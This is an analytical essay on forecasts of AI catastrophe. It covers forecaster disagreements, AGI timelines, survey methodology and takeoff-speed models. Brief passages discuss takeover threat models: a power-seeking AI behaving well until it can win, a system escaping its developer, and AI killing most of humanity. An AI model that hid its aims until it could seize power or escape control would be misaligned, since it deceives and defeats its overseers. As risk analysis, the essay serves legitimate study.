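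The sceptics accepted that all this was possible but saw no good reason to think it likely. They argued that only a small share of possible AI goals call for human extinction, and that an indifferent AI might leave people alone. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes without trying to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Others argued that deception and violence have drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would pick up human values. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek extinction at 15%, which he suspected some fellow sceptics would find high. His forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.5%, so the other steps in his reasoning must have cut the risk by a factor of thirty.

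One of those steps was the difficulty of killing everyone. Gus thought that an all-out nuclear war was very likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Claire mentioned Iqaluit in northern Canada, which has nearly 10,000 people and can only be reached by air or sea. Ike mentioned Papua New Guinea, where more than seven million people live in rural areas and largely feed themselves. The concerned participants replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could first remake the world so that few people lived out of reach, and would think of methods that humans can't.

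The organisers also asked for the probability that, at some time before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The answers give a rough test of how much the difficulty of reaching people in remote places matters, because this outcome doesn't require killing the last survivors. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32%. The difficulty of reaching remote places therefore accounts for a fair part of the ratio between the groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe, but without it they still differ by a factor of 32.

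The two groups also expected different responses from society. James compared humanity to an immune system. He thought an AI that did something bad would provoke people into stopping it from doing something worse. He noticed a paradox in this, because his low forecast depended partly on safety researchers staying worried enough to keep working on the problem. Riley, from the concerned group, answered that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and cited the world's record on nuclear weapons and climate change. Other concerned participants thought competition would push companies to take risks.

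These disputes rested on a more general one about where to start. The sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong and multiply the probabilities, while the concerned group listed what would have to go right. Teshi, a member of the concerned group, called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". The choice can greatly change the estimate. If a catastrophe requires five independent steps, each with even odds, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five such steps, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%.

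Blake and Wesley discussed this problem on a call. Blake thought the world was too complex for theories of doom to be reliable. Wesley agreed that it was complex but asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" He said that if nobody can foresee how things will turn out, it is odd to assume that humans do well in 99% of cases.

Each side cited precedents for its starting point. Blake pointed to past alarms, such as overpopulation and the millennium bug, that had sounded well reasoned but came to little. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. One member of the group cut their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct was less bleak than they had thought.

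Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups differ in worldview, and that the concerned group is more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed this. One objected that this willingness is a worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects, and that otherwise it might be special pleading for one idea. Another thought the difference came from what each group was arguing, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to supply a theory, while those who expect continuity can point to the historical record. The study covered only one subject, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

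### What the groups agreed on over a thousand years

A participant suggested the thousand-year questions, which covered six severe harms. Three were extinction caused by people using AI, by AI acting deliberately, or by AI accidentally. The fourth was a fall in population to below half its 2023 level. The last two were very low human well-being caused by people misusing AI or by AI itself. "Very low" meant that the median country scored under 4 out of 10 when its people rated their lives. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

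The yearly hazards in this table are calculated from the groups' median answers.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical | Yearly hazard, concerned | Yearly hazard, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.035% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% | | |

The sceptics' estimates for the three periods add up to 39.6% rather than 30% because they are medians, but the pattern is still clear. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger to come before 2100, while the sceptics' estimated hazard was slightly higher in the 22nd century than in this one. If the world reaches 2100 without severe harm, the sceptics would be the more worried group, as their forecasts imply about a 24% chance of severe harm after that, compared with about 8% for the concerned group.

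But the thousand-year question differs from the original one in two ways, because it extends the deadline and also counts many more outcomes. The survey included the broader set of harms by 2100 too, so the two changes can be taken one at a time:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
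| Severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Severe harm by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

About three quarters of the fall in the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, comes from counting more outcomes while keeping the deadline at 2100. This change lowers the ratio to 4.6 but widens the gap in percentage points. Moving the deadline to 3023 then narrows that gap and lowers the ratio further.

The groups also had different harms in mind. For the years before 2100, the sceptics' medians were 4% for very low well-being through human misuse, 2.5% for very low well-being caused by AI itself, 1% for the halving of the population, and less than 0.1% for all three forms of extinction together. Roughly six-sevenths of that total is very low well-being without mass death, which falls outside the usual definition of an AI catastrophe. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total.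 The survey doesn't break down the harms after 2100, so the 40% and the 30% may refer to quite different futures.

The way the organisers recruited people probably exaggerates the convergence as well. They chose the groups for their views on extinction by 2100, which made the gap on that question about as wide as it could be. The gap would tend to be smaller on a question that wasn't used for selection. This can't be the whole explanation, because the question about economic growth wasn't used for selection either and still separated the groups completely. But each group had only 11 people, so replacing two or three of them could change a median noticeably. The agreement is also looser than it appears from the medians, because the sceptics' 70% chance of avoiding severe harm for a thousand years was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's answers. And nobody knows whether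 people can forecast a thousand years ahead. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and many participants said their own long-range forecasts were speculative.

The survey has no forecast of existential catastrophe over the thousand years. The sceptics placed about a quarter of their thousand-year risk of severe harm before 2100. If their risk of existential catastrophe were spread over time in the same way, their 0.12% by 2100 would imply about 0.5% by 3023, far below the concerned group's figure for this century alone. The groups would then disagree about how dangerous AI is in the long run as well as about when the danger comes. Timing alone could explain the gap only if the sceptics expected extinction to come far later than the other harms. James's remarks about later centuries suggest this, and objections about slow adoption or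 a lack of robots weaken over several hundred years. But the argument that AI will rarely acquire a goal that requires killing everyone applies equally to 2050 and 2500.

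## When dangerous AI arrives, and whether the risk then falls

The two groups' forecasts can't show the effect of when dangerous AI arrives, because the groups also disagreed about how dangerous AI is. To isolate the effect of timing, we need a forecaster who has given a separate risk estimate for each possible arrival date.

One forecaster did this some time before 2025, when answering an online forum question about how the risk of existential catastrophe depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The left half of the table below gives that forecaster's numbers. The right half keeps the risks but uses hypothetical earlier arrival dates. Multiplying the risk by the chance of arrival gives each period's contribution to the total risk, in percentage points.

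| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Forecaster's chance of arrival | Contribution | Earlier dates: chance of arrival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8 | 60% | 36 |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4 | 25% | 13.75 |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | 10% | 5 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1 | 5% | 2.25 |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45 | 100% | 57 |

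With the earlier dates, the risk from AGI that arrives before 2030 rises from about 5.5% to 36%, but the total risk rises only from about 50% to 57%. Whatever the dates, the total stays between 45% and 65% because it is an average of risks in that range. The risk from arrival before 2030 can be anywhere from zero to 65%.

The total is so stable because this forecaster thinks extra time helps only a little. The forecaster divided the 50% chance of a good outcome into three parts: 10 points for worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy, 20 for worlds where researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, and 20 for worlds where governments and companies also slow down to give them time. A later arrival would make little difference if alignment is easy. It would help the technical work by giving the field time to grow, but the forecaster was unsure how it would affect cooperation,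 since later developers might care less about safety. Someone who thought twenty more years of research would remove most of the danger would put much lower risks at the bottom of the table, so their total would depend heavily on when dangerous AI arrives.

The 36% counts AGI that arrives before 2030, so it is not the probability of a catastrophe before 2030. A system built in 2029 might do its harm in 2035. When a reader asked whether the numbers implied that misaligned AGI always leads to catastrophe, the forecaster said no, and doubted that the first misaligned system would necessarily be enough to cause one. The total also has no end date, since "after 2060" includes any later year, such as 2150.

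### Arrival forecasts in 2026

Actual forecasts of arrival differ at least as much as the two sets of dates in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

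AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

The year by which experts give even odds of AGI is later than their 2050 median, because that median leaves out the 20% of cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Even odds overall require a 62.5% chance among the remaining cases (0.5 divided by 0.8), and a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches that level in about 2057.

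An older survey of AI researchers, from 2023, produced a similar date. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The review warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that the framing of the question can change the answers substantially.

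The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much earlier dates and moved them closer three times in 2026. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates had become slightly earlier again by August.

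The third change, on November 10, was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

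Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They estimated the arrival date in several ways. Extrapolating recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The full model, using only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

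The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on the same METR report. The authors also published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

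LEAP's AGI and AI that beats top experts are different milestones, but that difference hardly explains a two-decade gap between the forecasts. LEAP's milestone requires less skill, but its requirements about cost and commercial release could push the date back. The LEAP experts also answered about six months before the AI Futures Project's update, without METR's evidence. Some evidence suggests their dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including LEAP's, with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both experts and superforecasters had mostly expected slower progress.

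None of these milestones is quite the same as the arrival of dangerous AI (A in the earlier model). An AI that automates research, for example, might be harmless until it has built a successor. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI gains a capability from the dates of the point of no return, a visible AI takeover and everyone's death. In his account, Paul Christiano's latest warning is of a potential takeover within six to twelve months, not of mass deaths by a particular date.

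### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of AI catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median experts' answers, with the share of the century's risk that falls before 2031 in the last column:

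| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

As in the forum example, earlier progress raises the near-term risk by a larger factor than the long-term risk. But here the long-term risk also becomes five times as high, whereas the forum forecaster's total barely moved. One reason, according to the experts' written explanations, is that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this makes it more dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

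The condition may also change the experts' view of the technology. The forum forecaster assumed that AGI would arrive eventually and varied only the date. But if AI is still just an assistant in 2030, that is some evidence that AGI is hard to build and may not arrive this century, which would lower the risk by 2100 even if delay itself did nothing to make AI safer. The institute's figures don't separate this effect from any safety gained through delay.

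The last column bears most directly on people who agree about 2100 and disagree about 2030. Going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress raises the early share only from 4% to 10%. Two forecasters who accept the risks in the table, and differ only about how fast AI will improve by 2030, therefore can't be a factor of ten apart for 2030 while agreeing about 2100. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 60%, with slow progress as the only alternative. Their forecasts are 0.17% and 0.63% for 2030, and 2.8% and 6.8% for 2100. They disagree at both dates, and not by a great deal more at the earlier one. (As before, the shares come from medians, so individual experts may have quite different ones.)

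This differs from the forum example, in which the early share went from 11% to 63%, mostly because the forum figures date the risk by when AGI arrives and the LEAP figures date it by when people die. Even with rapid progress, superhuman systems might not arrive until near the end of 2030, leaving them little time to kill 800 million people before the deadline. Experts who assume rapid progress still place nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2030.

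The pace of AI progress also changes how AI compares with other dangers. The median expert attributed two-thirds of this century's catastrophe risk to AI under rapid progress, but only about 30% under slow progress.

The AI models on the AIRO dashboard are asked a narrower question. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later, then forecasts the risk assuming higher and lower scores. On September 10, 2026, the median forecast for March 10, 2027 was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute found that when each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a combined factor of 1.42. That would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%. The increase is much smaller than the experts' factor of 12.5, but a high score in six months is also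 a much weaker assumption than superhuman AI by 2030.

### How likely the experts think rapid progress is

To combine the slow and rapid forecasts into one, a reader needs the probability of each scenario. LEAP instead asked experts to predict what percentage of its panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. Its first report presented the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

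A share of votes is not a probability, as the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with an imaginary panel of 57 people. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The respondent expects 49 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 13 to choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of 49 and 13, weighted by their probabilities. That comes to about 21 people, or 37% of the panel. (The post gives 35%.)

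The reverse calculation is more troubling, because a respondent with the same view of the panel who answered 23%, which is 13 people out of 57, would have to think that rapid progress had no chance. We don't know how many respondents reasoned like this, and many may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the format, arguing that even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, it can count the panel's votes and score everyone's forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the question separates what a stubborn panellist believes from what that panellist expects the others to say. But titotal thinks one question can't do that, because the same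 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has even odds and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. So titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that the institute can score.

A reader who had spotted the problem earlier also complained that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. For a respondent who expects less progress than that, "slow" is still the closest choice, and the scenario might make faster progress seem more plausible.

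These objections concern the probabilities of the scenarios and mostly don't affect the catastrophe forecasts within each scenario. Those forecasts allow a rough check on the 23% chance of rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' overall catastrophe forecasts would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress based on their 0.3% for 2030, 25% based on their 2% for 2050, and 38% based on their 5% for 2100. Including a moderate scenario with a risk in between would lower all three estimates. The catastrophe forecasts therefore fit a chance of rapid progress of about a quarter or less, but medians don't have to combine the way one person's probabilities do, so the match with 23% could be luck.

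### Whether the hazard falls after arrival

Forecasters who agree about the arrival date can still disagree about what happens to the hazard afterwards. Imagine three who all expect dangerous AI at the start of 2028, and who all put the risk of catastrophe by the end of 2100 at 10%:

| Hazard after arrival | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for ten years, then close to zero | 3.1% | 10% | 10% |
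| Constant | 0.43% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Grows 5% a year | 0.05% | 0.64% | 10% |

The forecaster who expects ten dangerous years gives a probability for 2030 that is seven times as high as that of the forecaster who expects a constant hazard, and more than sixty times as high as that of the forecaster who expects a growing one. Unlike the LEAP scenarios, this disagreement can produce a large gap for 2030 and none for 2100.

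A short dangerous period of this kind is called the time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He thought that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this stage become much safer. The philosopher Toby Ord made this idea central to *The Precipice* (2020), in which he put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He put the risk from AI alone over the next century at about one in ten.

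Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* sets out a version of the argument common among people worried about AI. Misaligned AI makes the present dangerous, but if developers build and deploy a capable enough aligned system, it can stop misaligned ones and deal with other threats such as engineered pandemics. Humanity could then spread beyond Earth, so that no single disaster would reach everyone. If this is right, the risk falls soon after advanced AI arrives, because either the catastrophe has already happened or a powerful aligned system is protecting people.

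The risk might not fall, for many reasons. Aligned AI might speed up biotechnology and other dangerous fields faster than anyone can make them safe, or it might make the world richer without making it safer. Humanity might also survive AI and then face some later danger. Rethink Priorities divides the argument into 18 premises, calls all of them controversial to some degree, and thinks it reasonable to give the argument as a whole a low probability. But some of those premises are about ethics or the value of the distant future, and a forecaster can reject them and still expect the risk to fall.

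David Thorstad, also a philosopher, has criticised the time of perils most directly. His paper *High risk, low reward* disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because extinction is likely to come soon. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Preventing extinction in this century therefore gains little if the next century is just as dangerous.

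A time of perils would change that result. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the future is worth about 800 centuries, and the chance of extinction over a thousand years is 21%, compared with 89% if the risk stays at 20% per century. Thorstad argues that people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable must also believe that it will fall and stay very low, and that the case for expecting this is weak. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he calls the time of perils hypothesis unlikely.

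He objects partly to the shape of the curve. Few quantities rise for a while, then fall almost to zero and stay there forever, so he would give this pattern a tiny probability without a specific reason to expect it. One reply is that the alternatives are odd too. The risk can't have been 20% a century throughout history, or humans would almost certainly not be here. So anyone who accepts that it is 20% now must believe that it recently jumped, and a permanent jump is not obviously more plausible than a temporary peak.

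The two sides are arguing about a much longer period than the one that matters for forecasts up to 2100. Thorstad's time of perils can last several centuries, so the hazard need not fall before 2100. The forecaster in the table who expected ten dangerous years needs the hazard to fall sooner, but only to stay low until the end of the century, so Thorstad's doubts about permanent safety are a weak objection to that forecast. A forecaster would still need a reason to expect the danger to pass within a decade. The usual reason is that an aligned AI will quickly become powerful enough to stop the others.

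The LEAP experts seem to expect something in between. Their medians for the rapid scenario imply a yearly hazard of about 0.22% up to the end of 2030, 0.21% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.11% after that. The hazard halves only after 2050, when half of the century's risk is still to come. The concerned group in the 2023 study came much closer to expecting a time of perils, since it placed nearly all the danger before 2100.

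A forecaster's hazard curve can fall even if they don't expect AI to become less dangerous over time. Suppose they think advanced AI is equally likely to carry a constant hazard of 2% a year or no hazard at all. Their hazard is then 1% a year when AI arrives. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, the harmless possibility becomes more likely, and their hazard falls to about 0.54%.

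## How fast capabilities rise once AI does AI research

Takeoff speed largely determines whether the hazard spikes when advanced AI arrives or climbs slowly over decades. Much of the argument about takeoff concerns a feedback loop in which companies use AI to do AI research, which yields better AI that does more of the research. Some people expect this loop to produce runaway progress within months. Others expect a shortage of computing power or good ideas to slow it, or think society will adopt its products slowly however fast it runs.

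### A jump or a steep slope

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, expects a sudden jump in capabilities. He thinks AI may have fairly little effect on the world until some system can improve itself or outthink people in all areas, and that it could then far surpass them very quickly. He cites human evolution as one precedent, since a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet humans can do vastly more, including travel to the Moon. He also expects regulation and inertia to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so economic growth would give little warning of the jump.

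In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about the time before powerful AI exists. He expects weaker systems to have already changed the world by then, while people who expect a fast takeoff think such systems will be much less useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a long debate between the two, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

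Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because of competition. Before anyone builds an AI that can do everything, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and companies will already have spent heavily to profit from it. That leaves few large gains for one project to make all at once. He thinks evolution is a poor guide because it was not directed at producing technology, whereas AI development is. Yudkowsky replied that markets leave some opportunities unexploited, as when a startup succeeds where large companies failed. Christiano answered that startups rarely make sudden, unpredictable progress on a technical goal, and that those that do account for very little of overall technological progress.

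"Slow" is a misleading name for the takeoff Christiano expects. To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow about 19% a year. It has been growing at around 3%, which doubles it in 23 years. Suppose the first one-year doubling comes in 2035. If growth jumps straight from 3%, the economy at the end of 2034 is only 13% larger than it was four years earlier. In a slow takeoff, it has already doubled at least once within a four-year period. So for any given date of very powerful AI, a slow takeoff has larger effects beforehand.

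This makes a slow takeoff hard to combine with early dates. If the first one-year doubling came in 2030, a four-year doubling would have had to start by the beginning of 2026, and no such boom has begun. So anyone who expects superintelligence to have remade the economy by 2030 must expect a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. Christiano himself warned in 2026 about losing control of AI very soon, although the boom had not begun. He may have been worrying about the one-in-three case, or he may have changed his mind.

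Tom Davidson, who models takeoff mathematically, falls between the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes his 2023 model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Capabilities rise without sudden jumps in this model, but if AI passed the 20% mark at the start of 2027, superhuman systems would arrive around the end of 2030. Davidson and Daniel Eth have also studied whether software improvements alone could keep the process going without new chips.

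### How research feeds on itself

A better algorithm lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, or run more copies of the one it has. The copies write code, propose experiments and interpret the results. The experiments use computing time, and some lead to another improvement, which starts the cycle again. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. How fast capabilities rise depends on whether this cycle or the growing difficulty of finding improvements has the stronger effect.

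In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, roughly how much performance a company gets from a given amount of computing. Progress per year, written Ȧ, depends on the level already reached. If the number of researchers and chips stays fixed, a simple version is:

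Ȧ = c · A^ε

Here c is a constant and ε is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in A raises yearly progress by ε%. The growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, or c · A^(ε − 1). When ε is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, without further input. When ε is 1, the growth rate is constant. When ε is below 1, A keeps improving, but each doubling takes 2^(1 − ε) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

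| Elasticity ε | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

A fairly small difference in ε separates a takeoff that lasts a few years from one that lasts decades, and two well-informed people could easily disagree by that much. The formula can't hold forever when ε is above 1, because it implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Something has to stop the process, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

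Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. This growth doesn't show that ε is above 1, because companies were also adding researchers and chips. Studies that try to separate these effects have generally found that past progress was not self-sustaining. But until recently nearly all the researchers were human. Once AI does the research, a rise in A also increases the quantity and quality of research labour, and this extra loop could push the total effect above the threshold.

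Computing power may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half days, a speedup of only 1.8. Even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the pace. Better research taste would get around this limit by reducing the number of wasted experiments. If AI also needs only half as many experiments, the project takes three days, a speedup of 3.3.

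*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an earlier attempt to measure skill at choosing experiments. The post treats this skill as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. The forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* relied on the same idea, since unless AI chose experiments better than any human, hardware shortages and the time experiments take would soon have slowed progress.

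### When people and organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously as a possibility, but they argue that AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. A more capable model does not shorten those trials unless regulators and companies find new ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

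Some recent evidence suggests that high scores do not immediately turn into finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Slow adoption protects much better against some harms than others. A hospital can't have an accident with an AI system it hasn't bought, but someone could use a single model to help design a pathogen, and a system could escape from its developer before any customer uses it. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to be widely available and don't assume that slow adoption will be enough. They call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence. A forecaster who shares their view of the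 economy could still give a high probability of catastrophe by 2030 if they think the danger doesn't depend on wide use.

### Three hazard curves

If Yudkowsky is right, the hazard stays near zero until the jump and then spikes, so even the year before the jump would look safe. Forecasters who agree with him don't know when the jump will come, so they have to spread the risk over all the years in which it might. For example, a forecaster might give the jump a 5% chance of happening each year, if it hasn't already, and a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe within months if it does happen. Starting in January 2027, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 5.6% by the end of 2030 and 29% by the end of 2100.

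Like the first, a second forecaster expects dangerous AI this century and gives it a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, but expects years of extraordinary economic growth first. Since that growth hasn't started, this forecaster gives only a 1% chance that dangerous AI arrives in time to do its harm by the end of 2030. Their estimate of catastrophe risk is therefore 0.3% by the end of 2030 and about 30% by 2100. The two forecasters' estimates are close for the century but differ by a factor of 19 for the next four years.

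That gap shrinks a lot if the second forecaster is less sure. Someone who gives the jump a one-in-three chance, as Christiano once did, and otherwise agrees with the second forecaster gets about 2.1% by the end of 2030. Nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of a jump, even though they think a jump probably won't happen. For near-term forecasts, the probability a person gives a sudden jump can matter more than which takeoff they consider most likely.

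Continuous growth would also bring smaller harms earlier, such as accidents and attacks involving systems that can't yet kill a tenth of humanity. These might prompt people to act, and the hazard would rise over several years instead of all at once. But an AI that wanted to seize power would have reason to behave well while it was still likely to lose, so the harm could come suddenly even after years of steady growth in its abilities.

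If the pace depends on adoption, the risk in any given year rises as armies, power companies and banks hand more of their work to AI, and the total risk is spread over decades. The total could also be lower, because people would have more time to learn from failures. Kapoor and colleagues don't give a probability of catastrophe, so it isn't possible to say how much lower.

These curves also explain why a year without an economic boom or major AI disaster reassures some forecasters and not others. Suppose two people each give a 30% chance that dangerous AI will arrive within two years. The first expects a slow takeoff, and puts the chance of dramatic effects this year at 80% if dangerous AI is that close and 10% if it isn't. After a quiet year, this person should lower their estimate for the same two-year period from 30% to about 9%. The second expects a sudden jump, and puts the chance of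 dramatic effects this year at 15% if dangerous AI is that close and 10% if it isn't. This person should lower their estimate for that period only to 29%. Someone who expects adoption to take decades would also learn little, since they expected a quiet year whether or not AI eventually becomes dangerous.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

Economic data may therefore not settle the matter in time, so researchers have begun to measure the feedback loop directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the estimates that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates forward in November. METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The doubled pace they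 estimated applies to "well specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of what it saw was open to several interpretations. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed regular figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power. The figures on computing power would help show how much a shortage of chips limits the loop.

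If METR is right, AI sped up research well before it could replace researchers. That fits Christiano's and Davidson's views better than the view that AI contributes little until capabilities jump. But the speedup doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because research can run at twice its old speed while ε is still below 1.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, the skill that could get around the shortage of chips. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a small language model. The tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human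 attempt at each task.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human baseline, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. This is probably the most striking result of the year for anyone who expects a fast takeoff limited mainly by computing power.

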